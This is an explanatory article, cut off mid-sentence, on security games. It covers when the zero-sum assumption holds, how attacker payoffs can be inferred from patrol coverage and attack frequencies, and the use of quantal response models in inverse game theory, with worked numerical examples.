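# Inferring an Attacker's Objective in Security Games under a Zero-Sum Assumption

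## Security games and the zero-sum assumption

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who cannot protect every target, and an attacker, who chooses which one to hit. Game theorists developed it for agencies with more targets than guards. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) describes two programs built on the model: ARMOR, for placing police checkpoints and bomb-sniffing dogs at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS, for assigning US air marshals to flights.

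Any such program needs numbers for how much each side values each outcome. The defender can work out her own, at least roughly, but she has to guess the attacker's or infer them from what attackers do. Inference is hard because many different objectives can produce the same behaviour. Assuming that the game is zero-sum, so that whatever one side gains the other loses, simplifies the problem because a single set of numbers then describes both players. But this assumption can badly mislead the defender, because a burglar, a spy and a saboteur do not all want the exact opposite of what she wants.

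### Targets, coverage and four payoffs

In the standard model, the defender (she) has a few resources, such as patrols, to protect several targets. She usually randomises, since an attacker could exploit a fixed routine. The probability that she protects target i is its coverage, c_i. The attacker (he) picks one target each time, and the share of attacks on target i over many attacks is its attack frequency, a_i.

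Each target has four payoffs. A payoff, or utility, is a number for how much a player values an outcome. The defender and the attacker each have one payoff for an attack on the target when it is covered and one for an attack when it is not. *GUARD* (2025), a tool for generating realistic test games, uses the same four numbers. Korzhyk and colleagues add the restriction that covering a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. If the attacker chooses target i, the defender's average payoff is c_i times her covered payoff plus (1 − c_i) times her uncovered payoff, and the attacker's is the same weighted average of his own two payoffs.

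Here is a small game of theirs, with three targets and a single patrol that can be in only one place.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Defender, if uncovered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, if covered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attacker, if uncovered | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The attacker wants to get through and does not care where. The defender loses the same amount from a successful attack on any target, but she gains more from catching him at target 3 than at target 1, perhaps because an arrest at target 3 yields better evidence.

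Game theory gives the defender several ways to choose her coverage. Her *minimax strategy* minimizes the attacker's best achievable payoff. In this game, she covers each target a third of the time, which limits his average payoff to 2/3. If she covered any target less, he would attack it and get more. Her *maximin strategy* maximizes her own worst-case payoff. She covers the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, and her payoff averages 6/11 wherever he strikes.

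A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. It suits a situation where the two move without seeing each other's plans. In this game she covers each target a third of the time, and he attacks with frequencies 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. He gains nothing by switching targets, because all three are equally exposed. She gains nothing by changing her coverage, because sending the patrol to any one target earns her 6/11 on average. Her Nash coverage equals her minimax coverage here, as it does in every security game of this kind. He is indifferent among the targets, and his frequencies are the ones that balance her payoffs, but someone who saw only the attack record might conclude that he likes target 1 best.

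In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the defender commits to a coverage first, and the attacker observes it and responds. She again covers each target a third of the time, which leaves him indifferent between them. By the usual convention, he breaks the tie in her favour, so he attacks target 3 and her average payoff is 1. This convention is a mild assumption, since she could make him strictly prefer target 3 by covering it slightly less.

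### What "zero-sum" requires

A game is zero-sum if the two players' payoffs add up to zero in every outcome. Taken literally, this definition is too strict to be interesting, because the unit and zero point of a payoff scale are conventions, as they are for temperature. Suppose a thief sells a stolen database for 10,000 dollars, the breach costs the company a million dollars, and in every other outcome the company also loses 100 dollars for each dollar the thief gains. These payoffs don't add up to zero in dollars, but they cancel exactly if the company's losses are measured in units of 100 dollars and the thief's gains in single dollars.

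A change of units can make a game zero-sum only if the game is *strictly competitive*, meaning that the players rank all outcomes, and all lotteries over outcomes that their randomised strategies can produce, in exactly opposite order. If both players prefer the same outcome in even one pair, the game is not strictly competitive.

For a long time the literature was muddled about how far the two ideas differ. Some authors treated strictly competitive games as a wider class than zero-sum games, while Robert Aumann asserted that they were the same thing after a suitable choice of units and gave no proof. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), supplied one for games with finitely many actions. In a strictly competitive game there are always two numbers, k > 0 and m, such that in every outcome

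defender's payoff = −k × (attacker's payoff) + m.

Their combinatorial proof flips the sign of the defender's payoffs, then rescales both players' tables to run from 0 to 1. Under strict competition, the two tables must have their 1s in the same cells and their 0s in the same cells. Suppose the tables differ somewhere else, and consider the cell where they differ most. The players can mix between a 1-cell and a 0-cell so that the first table's average equals its entry in that cell. By strict competition, the second table's average must also equal its own entry there. The average gap between the tables, over the cells in the mixture, therefore equals the largest gap anywhere. But the mixture gives positive weight to a cell where the gap is zero, so the average gap must be smaller than the largest. This contradiction shows that the tables cannot differ. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024),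 in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, trace the idea back to Luce and Raiffa's 1957 textbook and prove it in its most general form so far, which also covers games with infinitely many strategies.

Khan and colleagues point out that the clause about lotteries matters because opposed rankings of the plain outcomes are not enough to make a game zero-sum. For example, a failed attack, a petty theft and a catastrophe might be worth 0, 1 and 2 to the attacker and 0, −1 and −10 to the defender. Their rankings are exactly opposed, but both prefer a guaranteed petty theft to a gamble with a 49% chance of catastrophe and a 51% chance of a failed attack, since the gamble is worth 0.98 to the attacker and −4.9 to the defender. When a defender dreads disasters more than her attacker relishes them, the two share an interest, and no rescaling of their payoffs makes the game zero-sum.

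Costs can break the condition as well. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) treats what it calls the weighted zero-sum case, where the defender's payoff is minus a fixed multiple of the attacker's. In that model, attacks can have a cost, and the attacker can choose not to attack at no cost. The payoffs can then fit the weighted zero-sum case only if every attack is also free, because an attack's cost lowers the attacker's payoff without raising the defender's.

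Strict competition is a demanding assumption in a security game. With three targets, the defender has six payoffs, and the same k and m must produce all six from the attacker's. In general, the defender's 2n payoffs for n targets are reduced to two free numbers. This reduction is why the assumption appeals to someone who wants to infer payoffs, and also why there is reason to be suspicious of it.

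### Two games that are not zero-sum

The three-target game above does not fit the formula. The attacker gets 0 whenever he is caught, so the formula would give the defender the same payoff m for a capture at any target, but her payoffs for a capture are 1, 2 and 3. This is also why her minimax and maximin coverage differed. In a finite zero-sum game, the defender's minimax, maximin, Nash and Stackelberg strategies are the same, so minimizing the attacker's best payoff also maximizes the payoff she can guarantee herself. In this game, minimax coverage can leave her with as little as 1/3, if he attacks target 1, while maximin coverage guarantees her 6/11 but lets him get 9/11 at target 3.

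A second example from Korzhyk and colleagues has only two targets.

| | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender, if covered | 1 | 3 |
| Defender, if uncovered | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker, if covered | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker, if uncovered | 1 | 3 |

If the attacker switches from target 1 to target 2, both players gain, regardless of the coverage. Korzhyk and colleagues have in mind an attacker who gives up on a heavily guarded, very sensitive site and attacks an unguarded one that matters little to the defender.

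The two games fail to be zero-sum in different ways, which matters for inference. In the second game, subtracting 1 from both of the defender's payoffs at target 1 and 5 from both at target 2 gives 0, −1, −2 and −3, exactly the negatives of the attacker's payoffs. This changes how much she prefers an attack on one target to an attack on the other, but she doesn't choose which target he attacks, so her best coverage against any given pattern of attacks stays the same. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) gives the general rule. Rescaling a player's payoffs, or adding a constant for each choice the opponent might make, never changes that player's best responses, and no other transformation that works payoff by payoff preserves them in every game. Someone who watches the two sides move simultaneously therefore cannot tell the second game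 from a zero-sum one.

Game theorists call a game *strategically zero-sum* if some positive multiples of the two players' payoff tables add up to a table in which every entry is the sum of a number that depends only on its row and a number that depends only on its column. *On Last-Iterate Convergence Beyond Zero-Sum Games* (2022) notes that strictly competitive games are a special case. The three-target game does not meet even this looser condition. If the rows are the targets the defender can cover and the columns are the targets the attacker can attack, then multiplying her table by u and his by v and adding them gives a table with u, 2u and 3u on the diagonal and v everywhere else. In a strategically zero-sum game, any two diagonal entries of this table must have the same sum as the other two corners of the square they form. For targets 1 and 2 this means 3u = 2v, and for targets 1 and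 3 it means 4u = 2v. Both hold only if u is zero, but u must be positive.

Korzhyk and colleagues state that the games in deployed applications are not zero-sum. They cite work by Vicki Bier, who observed that an attacker also cares about things that may hardly affect the defender, such as the cost of mounting the attack and the propaganda value of the target. *Defending a City from Multi-Drone Attacks* (2025) considers a zero-sum model but sets it aside as not general enough, because the two sides' objectives are often not exact opposites. The zero-sum assumption is still used mostly as an approximation and in the literature on inference.

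### What is left to infer

If the game is zero-sum and the defender knows her own payoffs, she can find the attacker's by flipping the signs. The unknown k and m don't affect what a rational attacker would choose, so observing him would teach her nothing new about his objective. Inference is useful only when someone lacks some of this knowledge. The literature contains four versions of this situation, often without distinguishing them.

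The simplest case is an outsider, such as a regulator, who watches an attacker and a defender and knows neither side's payoffs. Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, explicitly make their observer a third party to the game. This observer must see the complete strategy of both players, meaning the probability of every action in every situation, and know how actions lead from one situation to the next. In a one-shot security game, that means every c_i and every a_i. Ling, Fang and Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, needed less data. In a simulated game with two targets and five defensive resources, they recovered what the targets were worth from the defender's allocations alone. This worked only because the simulated defender knew the values and acted on them.

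A real defender may not know her own stakes. A hospital can be unsure how much harm losing each of its servers would do until it loses one. If the game is zero-sum, she can learn about her stakes from the attacker's choices, because the targets he attacks despite their protection are the ones whose loss would hurt her. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the cybersecurity use of its method in nearly these terms, as inferring the defender's underlying objectives from observed interactions between the two sides. The data are her coverage and his attacks. However, the method assumes that both players respond, imperfectly but sensibly, to the true payoffs, and a defender who does not know her stakes can hardly do that. It fits better where experienced staff have a good feel for what matters but nobody has put it into figures. Where even that feel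 is missing, only the attacker's choices are informative, and she would want to see how they shift as her coverage varies.

In the third version, the attacker privately knows what is at stake. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an intruder in a computer network who may want payment details or may want to reach the machine that controls physical equipment. His intent is drawn at random from a known list with known probabilities, and only he sees the result. Both players then act in stages. After each stage, the defender learns both sides' actions and the new state of the network, but she never observes a payoff. So she needs the list of possible intents, the probability of each, a payoff function for each, and a full record of moves. She also has to learn while defending, since attackers' goals may change between campaigns,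 and an attacker who knows she is learning has reason to hide his intent. The zero-sum assumption is strangest here because it makes her loss depend on what he wanted, so she loses more from the theft of the same file if he valued it more. This is sometimes right, because a buyer who prizes the file will do more damage with it, but often it will be wrong.

Finally, the payoffs may be known except for some weights. An analyst might score every target for the people present, the money within reach and the publicity an attack would bring, and assume that its value is a weighted sum of the three. Only the three weights are then unknown, however many targets there are. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011), in *Computational Rationalization*, and Liao and colleagues both set up their problems this way. The analyst needs the scores for each outcome and a sample of the actions both sides took, but not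 the underlying probabilities. However, the list of features has to be right. If the attacker chooses targets out of a grudge and the analyst has no score for grudges, the grudge's effect will be wrongly attributed to the other features.

None of the four versions accounts for undetected attacks, which never enter the record. Zhang and colleagues remark that accurate attack logs are very hard to obtain, yet the defender in their model still sees every move. Undetected attacks shrink the sample and can also bias it. In the three-target game, the attack frequencies are 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. If half the attacks on target 1 go unnoticed, the frequencies in the log become 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4, and targets 1 and 2 look equally popular. More data will not correct this, since the log converges on the wrong frequencies. Ling and colleagues avoided the log by working from the defender's moves alone, but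 this assumes that she has already responded correctly to attacks she may never have seen.

### Where the inverse problem came from

Inverse game theory recovers players' payoffs from their observed play, whereas ordinary game theory starts with payoffs and predicts behaviour. The inverse approach is related to several older methods. Economists have long inferred shoppers' tastes from their purchases, an approach called "revealed preference", and econometricians estimate firms' hidden costs from prices and sales. Engineers use inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning to infer the objective of a single decision-maker, for instance to teach a program to fly a helicopter from a pilot's demonstrations.

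Waugh and colleagues extended the engineers' single-agent version of the problem to several players in 2011 and called it the inverse equilibrium problem. An observer of one decision-maker can ask which payoffs make the behaviour optimal, but when there are several, what is optimal for one depends on the others. They therefore used regret, which is how much a player could have gained by acting differently. They also repeated a warning from the single-agent work that the problem is ill-posed. All-zero payoffs, for example, fit every data set perfectly, because any behaviour is rational if every outcome is worth zero to everyone. They therefore aimed mainly to predict behaviour, and chose the prediction that assumed least among those compatible with the evidence.

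*Inverse Game Theory* (Kuleshov and Schrijvers, 2016) gave the field its name. It showed that finding payoffs that fit a given equilibrium is easy, although computing a Nash equilibrium from known payoffs is intractable in general, even for two players. Once the strategies are fixed, the requirement that nobody gains by deviating becomes a list of linear inequalities in the unknown payoffs. A computer can solve these quickly for most of the game families that theorists study, provided that the structure of the game is known. To exclude the all-zero answer, Kuleshov and Schrijvers require each player's payoff parameters to sum to one.

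That result does not require the game to be zero-sum, but much later work assumed it for practical reasons. Kuleshov and Schrijvers start from a known equilibrium, whereas a real observer has only a finite, noisy sample of moves. The natural remedy is to propose some payoffs, compute how the players would behave, compare that with the sample, adjust and repeat, but this requires a hard equilibrium computation at every step. Ling and colleagues list further problems with using Nash equilibrium to predict behaviour. It often implies that players never take certain actions that real people do take. There may also be more than one equilibrium, and a tiny change in payoffs can make the predicted behaviour jump, so methods that improve their guess in small steps fail. They replaced it with quantal response, a model of imperfect choice in which players choose better options more often, but not always.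 In a two-player zero-sum game, the standard form of quantal response has exactly one equilibrium, which a computer can find efficiently and which shifts smoothly as the payoffs change. They left games that are not zero-sum to future work.

Others had made the same simplification for different reasons. Lin and colleagues used it because minimax play translates directly into linear constraints on the payoffs. Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, kept it but did not require the observed players to play well. By the time of *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025), zero-sum payoffs and quantal response had become a standard starting point because together they reduce recovering the payoffs to solving a system of linear equations. These reasons concern computation rather than what attackers want,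 and the computational case for the assumption is weakening. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025) drops both passive observation and equilibrium play. Its observer offers the players money and learns the payoffs from how they react. Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026), in *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, recover payoffs from noisy and inconsistent observations of firms competing in a market, where one firm's profit is not simply another's loss.

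## Reading payoffs from equilibrium play

Suppose an analyst knows exactly how often the defender covers each target and how often the attacker hits it, and also knows that the two are in a Nash equilibrium. Real data are never this good, so this is the most favourable case for inference. The analyst could still easily misread these frequencies, because each player's frequencies carry information about the other player's payoffs.

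### Three targets and two patrols

In an example game, two patrols defend three targets, and each patrol can protect any one target. An attack on a covered target gives both players 0. If target i is uncovered, an attack on it gains the attacker the target's value, v_i, and the defender loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum. The values are v_1 = 4, v_2 = 3 and v_3 = 2.

If the attacker goes for target i, he finds it unguarded with probability 1 − c_i, so his average payoff is (1 − c_i)v_i. He will spread his attacks over all the targets only if they are equally good to him. As *Continuation-Adjusted Full-Support Indifference in a Feedback Stackelberg Attacker–Defender Attrition Game* (2025) notes, the condition is all-or-nothing: once one target pays more than the others, he does best to attack it every time. In this game he does attack all three. If he ignored one, the defender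 would take her patrols off it, and he could then hit it for its full value. So in equilibrium

4(1 − c_1) = 3(1 − c_2) = 2(1 − c_3).

Let E be this common payoff. The chances of finding the targets unguarded are E/4, E/3 and E/2. Two patrols always leave exactly one target unguarded, so these chances add up to 1, which makes E equal to 12/13. The chances are therefore 3/13, 4/13 and 6/13, and the coverage probabilities are 10/13, 9/13 and 7/13.

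The defender's choice gives a second set of equations. Suppose she shifts a sliver of coverage, ε, from target 3 to target 1. On average she saves 4εa_1 at target 1 and loses an extra 2εa_3 at target 3. If the first amount is larger she should make the shift, and if it is smaller she should shift the other way. She is content to leave her coverage alone only if

4a_1 = 3a_2 = 2a_3.

The frequencies add up to 1, so they must be 3/13, 4/13 and 6/13.

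| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to both players | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage | 10/13 | 9/13 | 7/13 |
| Attack frequency | 3/13 | 4/13 | 6/13 |

The attacker hits the least valuable target most often, twice as often as the most valuable one. As in the single-patrol game, he is indifferent among the targets, and his attack frequencies give the defender no reason to move her patrols. If he attacked target 1 more often, she would guard it more, and he would then do better elsewhere.

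One objection is that an indifferent attacker has no reason to keep to the equilibrium frequencies. Game theorists answer that attackers need not randomize deliberately. If payoffs vary slightly from one attack to the next, in ways only the attacker knows, each attacker can strictly prefer one target, and their choices can still average out to the equilibrium frequencies over many attacks. This explanation works better for many burglars than for a single group that attacks twice in ten years.

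An analyst who sees the coverage can work backwards to the values. Since (1 − c_i)v_i is the same for every target, v_i is proportional to 1/(1 − c_i), which is 13/3, 13/4 and 13/6 for the three targets. These are in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2, which matches the true values except for scale. In this game the attack frequencies give the same answer, because 1/a_i produces the same three numbers.

Recovering the attacker's payoffs from coverage relied on knowing that a failed attack is worth 0 to him. Without this, we have two unknown payoffs but only one equation for each target. At target 1, the equation is (3/13) × uncovered payoff + (10/13) × covered payoff = 12/13. Payoffs of 4 and 0 satisfy it, but so do 14 and −3. An attacker who strongly wants target 1 but fears being caught there would therefore face the same coverage as one who wants it moderately and doesn't mind being caught.

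### An attacker with the opposite ranking

Now suppose the defender's losses stay at 4, 3 and 2, but the attacker values the targets at 2, 3 and 4. Target 3 might be an office that is minor to her but that he sees as a powerful symbol. His indifference condition becomes 2(1 − c_1) = 3(1 − c_2) = 4(1 − c_3), which gives coverage of 7/13, 9/13 and 10/13. Her condition is still 4a_1 = 3a_2 = 2a_3, because it contains only her own losses, so the attack frequencies do not change.

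| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the attacker | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Loss to the defender | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Coverage | 7/13 | 9/13 | 10/13 |
| Attack frequency | 3/13 | 4/13 | 6/13 |

An analyst who has only the attack record and assumes that the game is zero-sum would compute 1/a_i, get values in the ratio 4 : 3 : 2, and conclude that the attacker cares most about target 1 and least about target 3. The attacker's true ranking is the reverse. The analyst has recovered the defender's losses, and more data would only make him more confident in the wrong ranking.

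An analyst who assumes that the most frequently attacked target is the attacker's favourite would get the ranking right here but backwards in the first game, which has the same attack frequencies. Any rule based on those frequencies alone must therefore fail on at least one of the two attackers.

Political scientists found the same effect in law enforcement. *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis* (1989) describes the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", the mistake of treating an opponent's behavior as a fixed probability, like the chance of rain. A driver deciding whether to speed cannot treat the chance of meeting the police this way, because the police respond to how much drivers speed. If both sides move simultaneously, a heavier fine reduces policing but leaves the equilibrium rate of speeding unchanged. Changing one side's payoffs changes the other side's behavior, just as reversing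 the attacker's values changed the defender's patrols but not the attacks. Critics have objected that the result depends on neither side seeing the other's move first.

### The general result

Korzhyk and colleagues prove that this happens throughout the class of security games they study. They construct a zero-sum version of each game by keeping the attacker's payoffs and setting the defender's to the negatives of the attacker's. A simple change to the attack frequencies then turns an equilibrium of either game into an equilibrium of the other.

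The attacker's side of the argument is immediate. His payoffs are the same in both games, so a given coverage makes the same targets attractive to him in both. For the defender, let D_i be the amount she gains if target i is covered rather than uncovered when he attacks it, and let A_i be the amount he loses. If she changes her coverage from c′ to c in the original game, her average payoff changes by

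Σ a_i (c_i − c′_i) D_i.

In the zero-sum game, against an attacker with frequencies b_i, the same change is worth

Σ b_i (c_i − c′_i) A_i.

Let b_i = λ a_i D_i / A_i, where λ is the positive number that makes the b_i add up to 1. Every term of the second sum is then λ times the matching term of the first, so the defender prefers c to c′ in one game exactly when she does in the other. Therefore, c and a form a Nash equilibrium of the original game if and only if c and b form one of the zero-sum game.

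In the reversed example, D is (4, 3, 2) and A is (2, 3, 4), so the frequencies 3/13, 4/13 and 6/13 are multiplied by 2, 1 and 1/2. This gives 6/13, 4/13 and 3/13, which is how often the attacker would strike each target if the defender's losses matched his gains.

The defender's Nash and minimax strategies coincide in the zero-sum game, so they also coincide in the original game, and her own payoffs don't affect them. The attack frequencies, however, have to be reweighted. Korzhyk and colleagues show that the attacker has a single equilibrium strategy if each resource can protect any single target and no target is exactly on the boundary between being worth attacking and not. Over the targets he attacks, his frequencies are proportional to 1/D_i. His own payoffs affect which targets he attacks, but not the relative frequencies among them.

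The harm done by a false zero-sum assumption therefore depends on the data. In the reversed game, an analyst who sees only the coverage will recover the attacker's values correctly, whether or not he believes the game is zero-sum. If he does believe it, he will be wrong only about the defender's values. An analyst who makes the same assumption but sees only the attacks will be right about the defender and wrong about the attacker. Since attackers leave logs and defenders usually keep their patrol schedules secret, an outsider is more likely to have the attack data, which is less helpful for inferring the attacker's values.

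The same pattern holds when money, rather than the number of patrols, limits protection. In *Securing Infrastructure Facilities* (2018), the defender pays a price p for each facility she protects. If losing a facility would cost her an extra L, protection is worth buying when the probability of an attack there exceeds p/L, and she is indifferent when it equals p/L. This threshold is 1/10 for a facility whose loss costs ten times the price of protection and 1/4 for one whose loss costs four times the price. Where she randomises, the attack probability must equal the threshold, so the facility with the larger loss again draws fewer attacks. The price also provides the scale that was missing above, so an analyst who knows p can compute L in money by dividing p by the attack probability.

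### Attack frequency and exposure

Putting the two sets of indifference conditions together gives a relation that does not mention payoffs at all. If a failed attack is worth 0 to the attacker, 1 − c_i is proportional to 1/v_i. If the defender's stakes are the same as his, a_i is proportional to 1/v_i too. So over the targets he attacks,

**a_i is proportional to 1 − c_i.**

In a zero-sum equilibrium of this kind, each target's share of the attacks equals its share of the total exposure. In the first game, the attack probabilities equal the exposures themselves (3/13, 4/13 and 6/13) because the exposures happen to add up to 1. With K patrols and n targets, all of them attacked, the exposures add up to n − K, so a_i = (1 − c_i)/(n − K).

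Dividing one equilibrium condition by the other shows that the ratio of attack frequency to exposure, a_i/(1 − c_i), is proportional to v_i/D_i, the attacker's value for the target relative to the defender's stake in it. In the reversed game the ratios are 1/2, 1 and 2, which match the value ratios 2/4, 3/3 and 4/2. An analyst who has data on both attack frequencies and exposure can therefore recover both sets of values, each up to its own scale, without assuming how they are related, and can then test whether the game is zero-sum by checking whether the two sets are proportional.

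For the relation to hold, the game must be zero-sum and failure must also be equally bad for the attacker at every target. Suppose there are two targets and one patrol, and the attacker gets 4 from either target when it is uncovered. If he is caught, he gets 0 at target 1 but 2 at target 2, perhaps because even a failed attack there makes the news. The defender's payoffs are the negatives of his. In equilibrium, the patrol covers target 1 with probability 1/3 and target 2 with probability 2/3, which gives the attacker an expected payoff of 8/3 at either target. Since coverage saves the defender 4 at target 1 and only 2 at target 2, the attack frequencies are also 1/3 and 2/3. The better-protected target therefore attracts twice as many attacks, even though the game is zero-sum. An analyst who assumed that every capture was worth 0 to the attacker would wrongly conclude that the players' interests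 were not opposed.

### What the players have to know

These readings work because each player has adapted to the other's payoffs. The defender's coverage reflects what the attacker wants only if she knows what he wants or has found the right coverage by trial and error. The attack frequencies reflect the defender's stakes only if the attacker has learned them. Korzhyk and colleagues consider the second requirement much harder to justify in practice, and suggest that this difficulty may be why deployed systems use the Stackelberg model, in which the attacker needs to know only the defender's coverage.

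Under the Stackelberg model, an analyst can still infer payoffs from coverage but not from attack frequencies. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that if each resource can protect any subset of the targets on its schedule, every Stackelberg coverage is also a Nash coverage. In that case, the analyst can recover the attacker's values from coverage without knowing whether the attacker watched the patrols. But an attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour has no reason to randomise. In the reversed game, the defender's average losses at the three targets are 24/13, 12/13 and 6/13, so the attacker would attack target 3 every time. Putting frequencies of 0, 0 and 1 into the Nash formula would give meaningless payoffs.

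Scheduling constraints can also make coverage a misleading guide to the attacker's payoffs. An air marshal who flies out has to fly back, so coverage of the return flight may be a by-product of guarding the outbound one. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets, where a single resource must protect either targets 1 and 2 together or targets 3 and 4 together. In the only Nash equilibrium coverage, the defender always protects the first pair. The attacker still strikes target 2, because even a failed attack there is worth more to him than any other option. He never attacks target 1, but it is fully protected, so the formula 1/(1 − c_i) would give it an infinite value.

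Inferring payoffs is even harder when the attacker can strike several targets at once. In another of their examples, the defender has one resource and the attacker hits two of three targets. Target 1 is his favourite, but covering it barely reduces her loss if he hits it. In the only equilibrium, he attacks target 1 with certainty and she gives it no coverage, splitting her resource evenly between the other two. An analyst who took low coverage as a sign of low value to the attacker would rank his favourite last. If the same attacker could hit only one target, she would cover target 1 two-thirds of the time.

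*Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* shows when the reweighting argument holds in games where the attacker chooses a route through a network. It holds if he takes one route to one target. If he can attack several targets at once, reweighting each target separately may give frequencies that no single strategy of his could produce. The argument holds again if D_i/A_i is the same at every target, so that the defender's gain from protection is always in the same proportion to the attacker's loss. But the reweighting then changes nothing, and the equilibrium is already that of a zero-sum game.

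### Targets that nobody attacks

So far the attacker has hit every target, and each target has supplied an equation. Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) give the general rule for exact Nash play in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. All the actions a player uses must give him the same payoff. An action he never uses must give him no more than that, so it supplies only an inequality.

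If the two-patrol game gains a fourth target worth 0.9, and the others are still worth 4, 3 and 2, the defender leaves the new target unprotected. The attacker still ignores it, because he can get 12/13, or about 0.92, from each of the other three. The analyst learns only that the new target is worth at most 12/13, on the scale where target 1 is worth 4, and can't tell whether it is worth 0.9 or nothing.

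A target's attack frequency also jumps when its value crosses the bound. If the fourth target is worth 1 instead of 0.9, the equilibrium coverage is 19/25, 17/25, 13/25 and 1/25, and the attack frequencies are 3/25, 4/25, 6/25 and 12/25. This small rise in value takes the target from no attacks to nearly half of them, while its coverage rises from 0 to only 4%. An analyst who inferred from the sudden attacks that the target was highly valuable to the attacker would be badly wrong, because it is barely worth attacking.

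A target may also be missing from the log because the defender has a lot to lose there, since the attacker hits a target less often as her stake in it rises. If her loss at target 1 were 400 instead of 4, with the rest of the first game unchanged, he would attack it about 3 times in 1,000. A sample of 100 attacks would then have roughly a three in four chance of including none on target 1. The log would look the same as it would for a target he does not want, even though he values target 1 more than any other. The defender's coverage distinguishes the two cases, because she covers target 1 with probability 10/13 and never covers a target he does not want.

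Barbara and colleagues prove that the difficulty with rare actions is fundamental. Suppose a player has two actions. If he uses the first with a tiny probability π, the two must be equally good, but if he never uses it, it may be much worse. As π shrinks, the two cases become impossible to distinguish from a sample, but the sets of payoffs that fit them remain far apart. The number of observations needed to distinguish them grows roughly as 1/π, so no fixed number is always enough for exact equilibrium play. One of their remedies is to assume a known minimum probability for every action a player uses. In a security game, this amounts to assuming that losing any one target would not be too catastrophic for the defender.

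### One attack on a known coverage

A defender who does not know the attacker's payoffs would only by luck choose the coverage that makes him indifferent. More likely, she will choose some other coverage, and he will observe it and attack a single target. If he attacks target t, she learns that t was at least as good for him as each of the other targets. With n targets, this gives her n − 1 inequalities and no equations.

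In the two-patrol game, suppose the defender covers every target two-thirds of the time. An attacker with values 4, 3 and 2 attacks target 1. She can conclude that he values target 1 at least as much as either of the others, but she can't tell how much more, or which of the other two he prefers. He would make the same choice if his values were 4, 0 and 3. If she keeps the same coverage and he attacks a hundred more times, she will learn nothing further, because a perfectly rational attacker will make the same choice every time.

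She can learn more by changing the coverage. Suppose she gradually strengthens target 1, taking the extra coverage equally from the other two, and the attacker is about to switch to target 2 when her coverage reaches 8/11, 7/11 and 7/11. The two targets are then equally good to him, so 3/11 of his value for target 1 equals 4/11 of his value for target 2. This gives her the exact ratio of the two values, 4 : 3, instead of an inequality. She can find the switching point quickly by starting with one coverage that draws him to target 1 and another that draws him to target 2, then repeatedly testing the midpoint to halve the interval. Ten trials narrow it by a factor of about a thousand.

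Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, in *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity*, turn this idea into a method for defenders. For each target, the coverages that lead the attacker to choose it form a region bounded by flat surfaces. The defender can search these regions for her best coverage without working out the attacker's payoffs. The number of attacks she must observe grows only polynomially with the size of the game, provided no region is vanishingly small. *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for general Stackelberg games that drops several restrictive assumptions of earlier ones, but the number of observations it needs can still grow exponentially when both players have many actions. An earlier lower bound shows that no method can avoid this.

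Even a polynomial number of attacks is a lot for a defender to endure. Blum and colleagues accept that learning this way is questionable against terrorists but consider it reasonable against smugglers, whose attempts are routine. The defender also cannot learn some payoffs, however often she experiments. If one target is worse for the attacker than another under every coverage she can choose, he will never attack it, so she cannot learn how much worse it is. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* that this problem comes from assuming perfect rationality. If the attacker sometimes picks the worse target, the defender can measure the difference from how often he does so, because he makes that mistake more often when the two targets are closer in value.

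## Estimating payoffs from imperfect play

Most recent methods for inferring payoffs make use of players' mistakes by assuming quantal response instead of exact equilibrium.

### The quantal response equations

Suppose the attacker has m targets and the defender has n ways to deploy her resources. Let U(i, j) be the attacker's payoff when he attacks target i and the defender uses deployment j, and let q_j be the share of the time she uses deployment j. With a single patrol, deployment j means covering target j, so q_j is the coverage c_j.

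His average payoff from target i is U_i = Σ_j q_j U(i, j). In the standard "logit" form of quantal response, he attacks it with probability

a_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_k exp(λU_k).

If the game is zero-sum, her average loss from deployment j is L_j = Σ_i a_i U(i, j), and she uses it with probability

q_j = exp(−λL_j) / Σ_k exp(−λL_k).

A quantal response equilibrium is a pair of strategies that satisfies both sets of equations. The rationality parameter λ sets how strongly the players favour better options. They choose at random when λ = 0, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium as λ grows.

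These formulas can describe either players who misjudge each payoff by a random amount or players who earn a small bonus for being unpredictable. The bonus is 1/λ times the entropy of a player's strategy, which measures how evenly the strategy spreads probability over the options. Ling and colleagues use the second reading to explain why a zero-sum game has only one quantal response equilibrium. The bonus gives each player a single best reply to anything the opponent does and turns the game into a problem with a single saddle point.

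An exponential is never zero, so every target has a positive probability of attack and supplies an equation, not just an inequality. Taking logarithms gives

log(a_i / a_1) = λ(U_i − U_1) for each target other than target 1, and

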